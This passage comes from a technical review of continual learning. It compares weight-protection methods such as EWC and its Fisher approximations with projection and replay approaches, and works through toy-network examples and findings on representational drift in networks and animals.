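in both cases, because squaring removes the signs. The full Fisher matrix for this unit has $F$ in every position, and $\delta^{\top}F\delta$ comes to $F$ times the square of the summed changes. That is $F$ when the weights move together and zero when they alternate. The diagonal value is 100 times too low for the change that matters, and too high for the one that doesn't.

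Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Layers Matter*. The largest eigenvalue of a curvature matrix is the curvature in the steepest direction. For a matrix covering $d$ weights, this eigenvalue is at least the average diagonal entry and at most $d$ times that average. It reaches the upper bound only if the matrix has rank one, which means that all the curvature lies along a single direction, as in the 100-input unit. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the Fisher matrix is also approximately rank one in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

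Moser and colleagues also measured the largest eigenvalue for each layer of six pretrained image networks. Within each network, the most sensitive layer's eigenvalue was 22 to 195 times that of the least sensitive layer. In ResNet-50, the values were 3,167 for the first group of layers and 23.5 for the final classifier. These ratios don't show how a layer's eigenvalue compares with its diagonal entries. A very sensitive layer may also have large diagonal entries, in which case EWC already protects it more. Their theorem on the harm from ignoring sensitivity is similarly limited because it concerns a penalty that is equally strong on every weight.

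De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues provide more direct evidence in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on two handwritten-digit tasks. The network was small enough that they could compute the full Fisher matrix. The similarity between the diagonal and the full matrix was only about 0.09, on a scale where 1 means that two matrices are proportional. Since the diagonal is part of the full matrix, this means it holds less than 1% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries.

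They then trained several copies so that each reached 90% accuracy on the second task after the same number of steps. Diagonal EWC reduced forgetting of the first task compared with plain training, and a penalty with the full matrix reduced it further. This comparison is fairer than most because the copies learned the second task equally well.

Larger networks can't use the full matrix, but they can keep some of the interactions. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018) did this with the Kronecker-factored approximation in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*. Their network stayed above 90% test accuracy across 50 scrambled-digit tasks, well ahead of related methods. *Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) also favors this approximation over the diagonal because it captures the shape of the loss more accurately.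 All these repairs still penalize changes to weights, so the argument about joint movement counts against diagonal scores but not against weight protection in general.

### Changes that cancel before the output

Even a perfect Fisher matrix does not measure feature changes that cancel before the output, such as the harmless update to the fruit network. Suppose another network's output is $h_1 - h_2$, the difference between two hidden units, and further training raises both units by 1 on an old input. The output stays the same, but the hidden vector moves by $\sqrt{2}$.

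Let each hidden unit have one weight on an input of 1, so that raising both weights by 1 produces this change. The output's derivatives with respect to the two weights are 1 and −1. Up to a constant factor, the penalty with a perfect Fisher matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = 0$$

Trained networks have a lot of room for such changes. The last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 units. A linear head for five classes computes five scores from them, so at least 507 of the 512 dimensions have no effect on any score. Even with a shared head for 100 classes, at least 412 dimensions have no effect.

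Ordinary training noise is enough to make features drift. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) analysed a linear network that kept training after it had learned its task. They found that weight motion that changes the loss only fluctuates, but motion along the set of equally good solutions accumulates like diffusion, so the hidden representations drift while performance stays stable. Representations of more frequent inputs drift more slowly.

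Their network had no weight penalty, but a penalty based on the full curvature would hardly resist this motion near the old solution, because the loss is flat along the set of equally good solutions. A diagonal penalty would resist some of it, but only because it ignores how changes in different weights can offset each other.

Many implementations of EWC use the empirical Fisher, which protects even less than the output. Wiest derives it by asking what later training should leave unchanged. If the answer is the loss on each of $N$ old examples, and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, the first-order penalty is

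$$\frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(g_i^{\top}\delta\right)^2$$

This is exactly EWC with the full empirical Fisher matrix. The loss on an example is a single number, so many different outputs can have the same loss. For example, if a three-class network gives the correct class 60% and the other two 30% and 10%, swapping the 30% and the 10% leaves the loss unchanged. Wiest's improved version penalises the distance to the set of outputs with the same loss, so its underlying constraint also permits this swap.

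The empirical Fisher also underweights well-learned examples in the hidden layers. Liu and Chang analyse importance mainly in the final layer, because gradients from there propagate back to all earlier weights. The hidden features that support the network's most confident answers can therefore get the least protection.

van der Veldt and colleagues class weight penalties as incompatible with drift in the neuroscientists' sense. They class orthogonal methods, which confine updates to directions that leave old performance alone, as compatible with it. The distinction is less sharp than it looks. A penalty with a perfect Fisher matrix costs nothing in those same harmless directions, so the better the matrix, the more a weight penalty should behave like an orthogonal method.

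Kao and colleagues found stable responses in a network trained with natural continual learning. This is the best evidence against the argument, because the method uses a richer Fisher approximation than EWC. But the network had only 30 recurrent units for 15 tasks, so it may have had few free directions left, unlike a large language model.

### Small changes across many layers

For a stack of $L$ linear layers, applying the two-term formula to each layer in turn gives

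$$z'_L - z_L = \sum_{l=1}^{L} W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_{l+1}\,\Delta W_l\,z'_{l-1}$$

Each layer's local change passes through all the later layers and adds to their local changes, so the total change can be large even if every individual change is small.

In the simplest case, a signal of 1 passes through 48 layers that each multiply it by a weight of 1. If later training raises every weight by 1%, the signal comes out as $1.01^{48} = 1.61$. The three ways of scoring this update, with an importance of 1 for every weight, are:

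- The diagonal penalty is 48 × 0.01² = 0.0048.
- The full Fisher matrix gives (48 × 0.01)² = 0.23.
- The true squared change is 0.61² = 0.37, or 78 times the diagonal value.

A Kronecker-factored penalty would do no better than the diagonal here, because it only accounts for interactions between weights in the same layer, and each of these layers has only one weight. Moser and colleagues' analysis also assumes that layers don't interact, though they acknowledge that skip connections, normalisation and attention violate this assumption.

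This is close to a worst case, since every change pushes in the same direction. With random signs, the total would typically be about 7%. Importance scores do account for depth. The gradient for an early weight already includes the amplification in later layers, so an early weight with a large effect on the output gets a high score. The diagonal penalty leaves out only how changes in different layers add up.

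Moser and colleagues conclude that EWC should protect early layers strongly and let deeper ones move. They tested a version of EWC whose penalty changes by a constant factor from each layer to the next, and report that giving early layers more protection raised average performance and reduced forgetting.

Drift tends to be larger in later layers. Si and Qin found this under both replay and learning without forgetting, a method that trains the network to keep giving its earlier outputs on new data. The pattern could arise because drift accumulates with depth or because later layers hold more task-specific features, which is Si and Qin's explanation. Neither method protects weights, and the experiment doesn't separate drift that originates in a layer from drift inherited from earlier layers.

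Van der Veldt and colleagues propose that each brain region adds local plasticity to the drift it inherits. They base this on recordings in which drift is lowest in sensory and motor regions and highest in the hippocampus. If drift simply accumulated from input to output, it would be highest in motor regions. They explain this exception by pointing out that the brain's connections are rarely strictly feedforward. The hypothesis is reasonable for artificial networks too, but it can't be tested there with these recordings.

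### Importance scores that go out of date

Because EWC's importance scores stay fixed during later training, a weight can become important without gaining any protection.

Suppose a spare hidden unit has an incoming weight and an outgoing weight of 0.01 each. On an old input of 1, it adds only 0.0001 to the output. Changing either weight alone has little effect, so both get an importance of 0.0001. If training on a new task raises both to 1, the unit adds 1 to the output on the same input. The full Fisher matrix predicts a squared change in the output of about 0.0004, while the true value is about 1, roughly 2,500 times larger. Estimating importance more accurately at the old solution would not fix this, because the scores were already correct there.

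A result from De Haan and colleagues' small network may reflect this. They compared the penalty using the full Fisher matrix with their own method, which turns the penalty into a signal that acts on each neuron's activity while the network processes an example. Loss on the first task rose by a similar amount under both, but accuracy fell less under their method. They suspect the stored matrix had become misaligned as the weights moved, though they did not test this directly. Their method also relies on a stored diagonal, which they say becomes outdated in the same way.

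Importance scores can also accumulate. In *Affect and Effect*, Peire, Li and Schuller (2026) trained networks to recognise emotions from recordings of electrical brain activity, one person after another. EWC, SI and MAS normally add each person's scores to the earlier ones and never reset them, so the network becomes harder and harder to change. Noisy gradients make this worse, because the empirical Fisher score for a weight is its average squared gradient, which equals the square of the average gradient plus the variance. A weight whose gradient varies widely can therefore score high even if it has no consistent effect.

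In two datasets, none of the three methods performed significantly better than ordinary sequential training on people the network had not yet seen. Brain recordings vary unusually strongly between people, so the result may not transfer to images or text. It also concerns performance and gives little evidence about features. But it suggests that old importance scores can restrict weights that no longer matter while leaving newly important ones free to change.

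### One weight, many features

In *From Weights to Features*, Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026) propose penalising changes in a language model's sparse-autoencoder features instead of protecting its individual weights. They argue that individual weights are the wrong thing to protect because of superposition, the overlap between features in a layer that holds more features than units. This overlap means that a neuron and its weights take part in many unrelated concepts.

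Each neuron in the blocks examined adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers take as input. When these vectors in Gemma-2 9B, a Google language model, were written as combinations of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, the median neuron involved between 500 and 1,350 features, depending on the layer. A random vector in the model's 3,584-dimensional space would probably also need many features, so the count alone doesn't show that neurons are unusually entangled.

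If neurons do serve many features, a weight penalty that holds the old features in place also holds features that the next task needs to change. Lowering $\lambda$ lets the network learn the new task, but also lets the old features move.

Ning and colleagues tested this account in two ways, on a varied set of language tasks (TRACE) and a set of biomedical ones (MedCL). In the separability test, they picked the top 5% of units for each task in a pair and trained a linear classifier to predict each unit's task from its direction. The score is the ROC-AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random unit from one task above a random unit from the other, where 0.5 is chance.

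The exposure test measures how much protecting task A constrains task B. For weight protection, the test computes the fraction of each SAE feature's direction that lies in the space spanned by the vectors of task A's most important neurons. It then divides the average for task B's features (the collateral exposure) by the average for task A's features (the intended exposure). A ratio of 1 means that protecting A constrains B's features as much as A's. For feature protection, the test computes an analogous ratio from the overlap between the two tasks' top features.

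| Measurement | Benchmark | Neurons or weights | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability (ROC-AUC) | TRACE | 0.498 | 0.882 |
| Separability (ROC-AUC) | MedCL | 0.502 | 0.866 |
| Collateral-to-intended exposure | TRACE | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Collateral-to-intended exposure | MedCL | 0.96 | 0.61 |

The differences are large, but they don't show that tasks can't be distinguished by their weights. In the separability test, Ning and colleagues chose SAE features by how active they were and neurons by their Fisher importance, so the selection rule differed as well as the kind of unit. Features from a single layer also scored lower than the pooled features, with averages from 0.67 in the shallowest layer tested to 0.75 in the deepest.

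More importantly, chance-level separability doesn't show that two tasks use the same neurons. The tasks could use completely different neurons whose output vectors follow no pattern. A linear classifier would still fail to separate the two sets, but a weight penalty could protect one set and leave the other free to change.

The exposure ratio has a similar weakness. A random set of neurons would also give a ratio near 1, because a random subspace covers every direction about equally. The test also considers only what a neuron adds to the running total, not which inputs activate it. Two tasks can share an output direction while their inputs activate different neurons, so a penalty could treat the two tasks differently. The measurement does show that the neurons EWC ranks highest for a task have output directions that are barely specific to that task's features.

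Their results with EWC on Gemma fit the breadth argument better. They tried four strengths, from $\lambda = 10$ to $\lambda = 10{,}000$. Plasticity here is a task's score just after training on it, averaged over the eight TRACE tasks. Retention is the final score divided by that earlier score, capped at 1 and averaged the same way. This average includes the last task, which always counts as 1.

- Without protection, retention was 0.693 and plasticity 0.564 (means of three training runs).
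- With $\lambda = 100$, retention was 0.896 and plasticity 0.584 (also three runs).
- With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, retention was 0.991 and plasticity 0.412 (one run).

Multiplying retention by plasticity roughly gives the average final score, which is about 0.52 for the weaker penalty and 0.41 for the stronger one. With the stronger penalty, the model retained nearly everything it learned, but it learned so much less that it scored only slightly above the unprotected model's 0.38. Because each penalty strength was ten times the one before and the highest was run only once, these results can't show exactly how much plasticity is lost as retention rises.

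On a second model, Llama-3.1 8B, EWC with $\lambda = 100$ raised retention from 0.918 without protection to 0.973, while plasticity fell only slightly, from 0.607 to 0.578. Ning and colleagues' stronger claim, that any $\lambda$ high enough to prevent forgetting suppresses new learning, fits the Gemma results much better than the Llama ones.

Retention and plasticity are also task scores, and a low score is weak evidence that features have moved. De Haan and colleagues showed this by freezing a pretrained ResNet-18 and training only one hidden layer and an output layer on top. On five two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, EWC scored 95.5% when the network was given the task identity and 20.9% when it chose among all ten classes. Ordinary training scored 95.5% and 19.6%. The encoder's features could not drift, so the low ten-class scores must have come from the layers above.

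Their explanation is that every example of a new class lowers the scores of old classes in the shared output layer. The effect varies from example to example, but for given weights, a weight penalty adds the same correction for every example. In their small digit network, even a penalty with the full Fisher matrix failed for this reason. Some forgetting that critics might attribute to drifting features therefore has another cause, and protecting the encoder's features would not prevent it.

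### A frozen backbone with moving features

Even freezing every weight in a pretrained network doesn't keep its features fixed when the prompts are learned, because the activations depend on the prompt as well as on the image or text.

Suppose a layer computes $W_x x + W_p p$ from an example $x$ and a prompt $p$. If training on a new task changes the prompt by $\Delta p$ but leaves both weight matrices unchanged, the layer's response to every old example changes by $W_p\,\Delta p$. In the two-term formula, $\Delta W$ is zero throughout the backbone, and all the drift comes from the change in the input.

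Krukowski and colleagues describe this problem in prompt-based continual learning. They developed InTAct partly to address it, by limiting how shared layers change within old activation ranges. Some prompt-based systems choose prompts from a pool by comparing each input with learned keys. If the keys change during later training, the system may choose a different prompt for an old input, which can change that input's representation abruptly. The problem is worst when the type of input changes from task to task and the network isn't told which task an input belongs to.

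A defender of weight protection can fairly reply that prompts and keys are trained parameters too, so a penalty should cover them. Unlike the argument about cancelling changes, then, the argument about prompts and keys shows only that protecting the backbone's weights does not protect everything that determines its features.

### When a penalty on features is a penalty on weights

Some penalties on feature change are themselves penalties on weights. Take a single linear layer with old inputs $x$ that stay the same, and let only the layer's own weights change. The average squared drift is

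$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}\left(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^{\top}\right), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[xx^{\top}\right]$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the uncentered covariance of the inputs. The right-hand side is a quadratic penalty on weight changes, like EWC's, and needs no stored examples once $\Sigma$ is known.

For the unit with 100 inputs equal to 1, every entry of $\Sigma$ is 1, and the formula gives 1 when the weights move together and 0 when their changes alternate in sign. Keeping only the diagonal of $\Sigma$ gives 0.01 in both cases, which is the same mistake as before. For the network with output $h_1 - h_2$, the formula gives 2, so it also detects the change that a perfect Fisher matrix misses. Storage isn't necessarily an obstacle either. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $\Sigma$ has about 16.8 million entries, the same number as EWC's importance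 scores.

The Kronecker-factored approximation already contains this covariance. For one layer its penalty has the form

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(B\,\Delta W\,A\,\Delta W^{\top}\right)$$

where $A$ is the covariance of the layer's inputs and $B$ records how strongly, and in which combinations, the layer's units affect the network's output. If $B$ is replaced by the identity matrix, the result is exactly the average squared drift. The choice of $B$ is therefore one place where the two camps differ. Someone who wants to protect outputs uses the $B$ that comes from the output, and accepts that hidden features can move where the readout doesn't respond. Someone who wants to protect the features themselves counts every direction equally.

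Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, extend the idea to a whole network. They study task arithmetic, in which researchers fine-tune copies of a pretrained model on different tasks and add the resulting weight changes together. Adding one task's weight change, $\tau$, can alter the last-layer activations for another task. If they replace the network by its linear approximation around the pretrained weights $\theta_0$, the average squared drift is exactly

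$$\alpha^2\,\tau^{\top}G\,\tau, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_x\left[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the scale at which they add the change and $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the last-layer activations with respect to all the weights. $G$ belongs to the same family of curvature matrices as the Fisher. It is also just as large, which makes it infeasible to store even for small networks, so they use the Kronecker-factored approximation.

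Wiest's derivation supports the same conclusion. It works for any differentiable quantity, not only the loss. Applied to the activation of a hidden feature, it produces a weight penalty that protects the feature to first order.

The dispute is thus partly about which metric to use for weight changes, and on which inputs to compute it. Some of the dispute remains because the single-layer formula covers only local drift and assumes that the layer's inputs don't change. In the two-term formula, the weight change multiplies the new input $z'$. Once earlier layers have drifted, a covariance stored at the end of the old task describes inputs that the layer no longer receives. Updating it requires running old examples, or a good substitute for them, through the current network.

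## The case that features can move without being forgotten

In the ResNet-18 that Si and Qin trained with replay, the activations for old images kept changing while accuracy on those images stayed high. *Keep Moving* (Anthes, Thorat and colleagues, 2023) explains how this is possible by dividing every change in a layer's activations into a part that affects the output of the old task's readout and a part that doesn't. On this view, only the first part can cause forgetting, and suppressing the second part makes new learning harder without helping the old task.

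### What a readout responds to

Let the row vector $h$ be the last hidden layer's activations for an old input, and let $W_R$ be the old task's readout, with one row of weights per class. The class scores are $hW_R^{\top}$ plus a constant for each class. Later training changes $h$ by $\Delta h$, while the old readout stays fixed.

The rows of $W_R$ span a subspace of the activation space, which Anthes and colleagues call the readout's range. The directions perpendicular to all of these rows form its null space. If the columns of $C$ and $N$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the range and the null space, then

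$$\Delta h = \Delta h\,CC^{\top} + \Delta h\,NN^{\top}$$

Because $N^{\top}W_R^{\top} = 0$, the second part adds nothing to any class score, however large it is.

In the fruit network, the readout (A minus twice B) has a single row, (1, −2). Its range is the line in that direction, and its null space is the line through (2, 1). The harmless update moved the grapefruit's activations by (0.3, 0.15), which is 0.15 times (2, 1) and so lies entirely in the null space. The harmful update splits into

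$$(-0.3,\ 0.3) = (-0.18,\ 0.36) + (-0.12,\ -0.06)$$

The range part lowers the score by 0.18 + 2 × 0.36 = 0.9, which is the entire drop. The null-space part changes the score by −0.12 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.

Movement in the range doesn't always do harm. It may raise a score that was already correct, or raise all the class scores by the same amount, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. A method therefore needs to protect at most the range.

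### Strong weight penalties restrict both parts

Anthes and colleagues used this split to compare five methods: EWC, Synaptic Intelligence, Learning without Forgetting, replay and gradient episodic memory (GEM). GEM checks each update against stored images and changes its direction if the update would increase the loss on an old task. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of images, and then on ten tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100. Each task had its own readout, which they froze after training on that task.

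They ran each method at many strengths, measuring stability as final accuracy on CIFAR-10 and plasticity as accuracy on the eleventh task. They then compared the methods at three levels of stability, approximately matched across methods. At each level, they measured how far the activations for CIFAR-10 images had moved in the range and in the null space of the CIFAR-10 readout.

Increasing the strength of EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and Learning without Forgetting made the activations move less in both subspaces, and the network learned the last task less well. With replay or GEM, the network reached high stability without losing plasticity, and its activations kept moving in both subspaces. EWC and replay differed in the same way in a slimmed-down ResNet-18 that learned five tasks of 40 classes from TinyImageNet.

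EWC probably can't separate the two subspaces because its diagonal penalty treats each weight separately, while staying in the null space requires coordinated changes, such as changing unit A exactly twice as much as unit B in the fruit network. Both weight penalties in the comparison were diagonal, so the result provides little evidence about non-diagonal ones. The EWC version came from the Avalanche library, which uses a shortcut to compute importance, but van de Ven's comparison suggests that this shortcut is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

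Replay also had more information to work with. Its largest buffer held 60,000 images, more than half of all the earlier training data. Anthes and colleagues suggest that replay could allow movement even in the range because the stored examples show which parts of the range the old data occupy.

### Learning only where the old readout can't see

These methods differ in many ways besides where they let activations move. To isolate that factor, Anthes and colleagues built a linear network with one hidden layer of 11 units and trained it on the digits 0 to 4, then on 5 to 9. During the second task, they multiplied each gradient for the hidden layer by

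$$A = \alpha\,CC^{\top} + \beta\,NN^{\top}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much learning they allow in the old readout's range, and $\beta$ how much in its null space. Ordinary training has both at 1.

- Lowering $\alpha$ to 0 made the first task as stable as freezing the hidden layer completely. The network still learned the second task as well as with ordinary training.
- Lowering $\beta$ as well made the second task harder to learn and did nothing for the first.

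This is causal evidence for the theory, but the network had more dimensions than the two tasks needed. A five-class readout spans at most five of the 11 dimensions, which leaves at least six for a second task that needs no more than five. After the second task, the two readouts could together span ten dimensions, leaving only one for a third task.

In a deep network, knowing the readout's null space isn't enough to find the safe weight changes in earlier layers. Gradient projection deals with this by working in the space of weights. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019), the starting point is the gradient of each old class score with respect to all the weights. It gives the direction in which a small step changes that score most, and a small step perpendicular to it leaves the score unchanged. The method stores these gradients, converts them into perpendicular unit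 vectors $v_k$, and removes the corresponding components from each new gradient $g$:

$$\tilde g = g - \sum_k (g \cdot v_k)\,v_k$$

An old task with $n$ examples and $c$ classes supplies $n \times c$ gradients, although a version that uses less storage keeps one per example. As with EWC, the guarantee is local, because the stored gradients describe the network at the end of the old task and become less accurate as the weights move.

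Anthes and colleagues repeated their experiment with a variant of this method in a network with ten convolutional layers, which learned two five-class tasks from CIFAR-10. They recomputed gradients of the first task's loss every 200 steps. Blocking all learning in the directions spanned by those gradients preserved the first task almost completely and reduced plasticity only slightly. Restricting the remaining directions as well reduced plasticity far more. The projected network did better than EWC on both tasks, but unlike EWC it needed data from the first task throughout training. The experiment is therefore a better test of the theory than of a practical method, and Anthes and colleagues present their approach as a diagnostic tool.

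Unlike in the linear case, partly reducing $\alpha$ did not smoothly reduce movement in the old readout's range. The deep network seems to have found solutions that used the range even when learning there was slow, so a soft restriction may protect less than its strength suggests.

### Some projection methods prevent drift

Other projection methods protect a layer's response to old inputs, whether or not the readout uses that response. They can do this because a layer's gradient is built from its inputs. For a linear layer with squared error, the gradient over a batch is $\sum_i \delta_i x_i^{\top}$, where $x_i$ is an input and $\delta_i$ its error. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) keeps new updates out of the space that old inputs occupied. If $\Delta W x = 0$ for every old input at every layer, the old activations can't drift.

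In the fruit network, the grapefruit has yellowness 2 and roundness 1, so this rule allows a unit's weights to change only in proportion to (1, −2), because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The banana has yellowness 2 and roundness 0, which rules out those changes. The two fruits together span the input space, so no update remains. A rule based on the readout requires only that unit A's weights change by twice as much as unit B's. It protects the score of every fruit and still allows the network to learn. The harmless update satisfied this rule by adding 0.1 to both of unit A's weights and 0.05 to both of unit B's.

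Kao and colleagues describe both kinds of restriction with one formula, in which an update is $P_L\,G\,P_R$ for a gradient matrix $G$. Here $P_R$ depends on the layer's old inputs, and $P_L$ restricts how the layer's outputs may change. DOWM, a projection method for recurrent networks, builds both projections from old activity. In the 15-task digit experiment, it produced almost no drift in early tasks, even less than natural continual learning. It preserved the first task well but did worse on later ones, which Kao and colleagues attribute to DOWM overestimating how many dimensions the old tasks need.

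This kind of protection also limits new learning in pretrained image models. *BISECT* (Saliencro, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked the directions of a vision transformer's activations by how much old tasks used them. The least-used 30% of directions, where a null-space method would put new learning, held only 5.5% of a new task's feature energy (its summed squared activations). When a low-rank adapter's input directions are fixed in advance, the upper limit on its gradient is proportional to the square root of the feature energy in those directions. Confining the adapter to the least-used directions therefore lowers this limit to about 23% of its value with all directions available.

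On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, an adapter method that projects into the null space reached 49.4%, compared with 53.0% for an unprotected adapter. But the same method beat the unprotected adapter on ImageNet-R, so the restriction doesn't always do more harm than good.

The first layer's inputs often span nearly every direction, so projecting on the input side can't remove much of the interference there. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) argues that new gradients in early layers line up with the directions most harmful to old tasks mainly because the layers above pass on only a few directions. It proposes adding a projection based on those later layers. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) still works on the input side. It confines updates to directions that old inputs barely use, which bounds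 how much old outputs can change.

### Replay, drift and the cost of anchoring

Si and Qin also tested whether a skill can survive drift when the representation unfolds over time. They trained a recurrent network with 256 hidden units on 18 cognitive tasks, one after another. In each trial, the network received a stimulus direction on a ring and had to respond according to a rule, such as pointing towards the stimulus or away from it, sometimes after a delay. After training on each task, they recorded the hidden activity on trials of one early task.

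The network forgot almost every earlier task without protection, but replaying 300 stored trials per task kept nearly all accuracies at 95% or higher. The correlation between old and new trajectories of hidden activity still fell steadily, to 0.59 at the largest separation. Each unit's average activity over a trial was better preserved (about 0.63) than the timing of its activity (about 0.43). States from the same phase of a trial also remained more alike than states from different phases, so the network kept the broad organisation of the task while individual units changed their roles.

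In the image network, Learning without Forgetting fell between EWC and replay in the amount of drift. In the recurrent network, neither EWC nor Learning without Forgetting worked reliably enough to compare. Si and Qin did not match the methods for retention, new learning or how far the weights moved, so their results from the near-frozen EWC network can't show that suppressing drift is what made later tasks hard to learn.

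In a further experiment, Si and Qin varied the amount of drift while keeping replay in the image network. They penalised changes to the activations for a fixed set of task 1 images in the two deepest stages. Stronger penalties reduced drift and left task 1 accuracy intact, but replay was already preserving task 1, so the penalties' main effect on performance was to lower average accuracy on newly introduced tasks. Si and Qin note that the penalty also changes the optimisation problem, and that another way of anchoring the representation might reduce accuracy on new tasks less.

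The harm done by the penalty seems to depend on which directions it holds still. In *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained four pretrained image networks with replay and recorded the main directions in which old activations moved during the second task. Later drift occurred more along these 8 to 24 directions than along comparable random ones. When two copies of a network learned different second tasks and then the same later tasks, each copy drifted more along the directions from its own history.

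They then penalised movement along these directions while the network learned its final task, and compared the result with penalties on random subspaces that removed a similar amount of drift. In all eight combinations of network and dataset, accuracy on the new task, averaged over its five epochs of training, was lower when the penalty applied to the early directions than when it applied to random ones, by 6.5 to 21.6 percentage points. With the same penalty strength for both kinds of subspace, the difference was only 0.4 to 8.3 points, and three of the eight confidence intervals included zero. The effect on old tasks was mixed. The new-task figures partly measure how quickly a network learns, so they don't show that it would end up worse after longer training.

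Natural continual learning is evidence against the idea that a network must drift to learn. In Kao and colleagues' digit experiment, it kept old responses stable and still outperformed earlier projection methods. Stable features are therefore compatible with good new learning, at least in a small network that is given the identity of each task. The anchoring experiments show only that some ways of keeping features stable impair new learning.

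### Drift in animals

Van der Veldt and colleagues describe drift recorded in rodents, primates, songbirds, zebrafish and humans. In mice, hippocampal responses to a familiar place drift faster when the animal visits it more often. Large populations of neurons often carry stable information about the place or stimulus even as individual cells change. Drift and the turnover of connections between neurons both slow with age.

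Drift isn't universal, however. When bats fly fixed routes, their neurons' spatial responses stay very stable, and face-selective neurons in monkeys can keep their preferences for months. In zebra finches, the neurons that drive a well-learned song can drift during practice singing or after sleep, but they hardly drift when the bird sings the stereotyped version. Biological memory can therefore persist whether neural activity is stable or changing, and the recordings don't show that the change helps.

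Van der Veldt and colleagues group methods for artificial networks by whether they allow drift. They classify weight penalties and frozen task-specific components as incompatible with drift, and replay, orthogonal methods, and methods that preserve outputs as compatible with it. Researchers also reset some weights or add noise to keep networks able to learn, and combining either technique with a method that prevents forgetting could induce drift.

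Orthogonal methods should be split into two groups, because projections based on the readout allow hidden activations to drift, while projections based on old inputs suppress that drift. Output-preserving methods also vary. Learning without Forgetting permits some drift, but Anthes and colleagues found that it restricted drift in both subspaces when tuned for high stability.

van der Veldt and colleagues regard drift as a by-product of balancing stability and plasticity, with no obvious benefit for stability. This fits the anchoring results, since a penalty that blocks drift also blocks the weight changes that cause it, and new tasks may need those changes. Si and Qin say that their data fit this explanation as well as one in which drift itself supports learning.

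Training noise can also cause drift without any new task. Pashakhanloo (2025) studied four simple kinds of network in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* and traced some of that noise to the parts of an input that the network has learned to ignore. When an input contains both ignored and task-relevant parts, the update slightly disturbs the weights, and over time these disturbances rotate the representation of the relevant part. Drift was faster when the ignored part varied more or had more dimensions. In three of the networks, the drift rate grew with the cube of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate would cut the drift rate to an eighth.

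How new learning affects drift in animals is still unclear. Van der Veldt and colleagues cite theoretical work in which learning new tasks speeds up drift in the representations of old ones, and mouse recordings in which exposure to new environments slowed drift. The mice had no task with a measurable choice, so the recordings can't show whether performance stayed stable.

### Other readers and later tasks

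A change that leaves one readout's output the same may alter another's. Suppose a researcher fitted a probe to the fruit network before the harmless update, and the probe estimates yellowness as half the sum of units A and B. Before the update, it gives the correct value for the grapefruit, 2. After the update it gives 2.225, an error of 11%, even though the grapefruit score hasn't changed.

Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2024), in *Continual learning in artificial neural networks as a computational framework*, found the same problem in trained networks. They taught networks six image tasks in turn, projecting each new gradient so that it would not affect old readouts. Accuracy on the first task stayed stable. They also trained a separate linear classifier on the first task's activations at each stage of learning. Each classifier worked poorly on activations from other stages, and worse the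 further apart the stages were. A stable readout clearly existed, but the separate classifiers had relied on other directions.

The standard tests that neuroscientists use for drift could not reliably distinguish these networks from others in which the old readouts adapted as the activations moved. A decoder's failure on later brain recordings is therefore weak evidence that the brain's own readouts fail too.

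An update that is harmless to one reader can also cause errors by changing the score of another reader in the same network. Suppose the fruit network gains a lemon class with the score 2A + B − 6.5. The original grapefruit scores 1 as a grapefruit and 0.5 as a lemon. If the harmless update comes after the lemon class is added, the grapefruit score stays at 1 but the lemon score rises to 1.25, so the network misclassifies the grapefruit as a lemon. Separate heads for each task avoid this competition, and both Anthes and colleagues and Si and Qin gave their networks the task identity. Anthes and colleagues expect their account to extend to class-incremental learning, but there the protected range must include the differences between old and new classes as well as those among old classes.

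A defender of moving features can reply that a new readout doesn't need the old activations, because it can be trained on the current ones as long as they still contain the information. Anthes and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the features old readouts use are also the most likely to help with later tasks, especially when the tasks have similar images. Protection based on old readouts puts no pressure on a network to keep a feature that none of its tasks has used so far, even if a future task will need it.

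The null space also shrinks as tasks accumulate. In the 128-unit layer of the CIFAR experiment, ten earlier readouts with ten classes each could span 100 dimensions, leaving 28 free for the eleventh task. Readouts that share directions would leave more. In deeper networks each layer adds its own constraints, and Anthes and colleagues warn that together these may leave too few directions for new learning. Replay constrains only the outputs on stored examples, so it doesn't have to keep whole dimensions fixed, but it requires keeping some of the old data.

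## Whether a feature that has moved is lost or only misread

The harmful update to the fruit network cut the original grapefruit's score from 1 to 0.1, but a new readout can restore it. If the weight on unit A rises from 1 to 4/3 and the weight on unit B stays at −2, the grapefruit scores 4/3 × 2.7 − 2 × 1.3 = 1 again, and every other fruit also gets its original score back. The network still encoded yellowness and roundness, but the old readout misread them. If further training had instead turned unit B into a copy of unit A, both units would output yellowness plus roundness, and the separate values would be lost because no readout could recover them from the sum.

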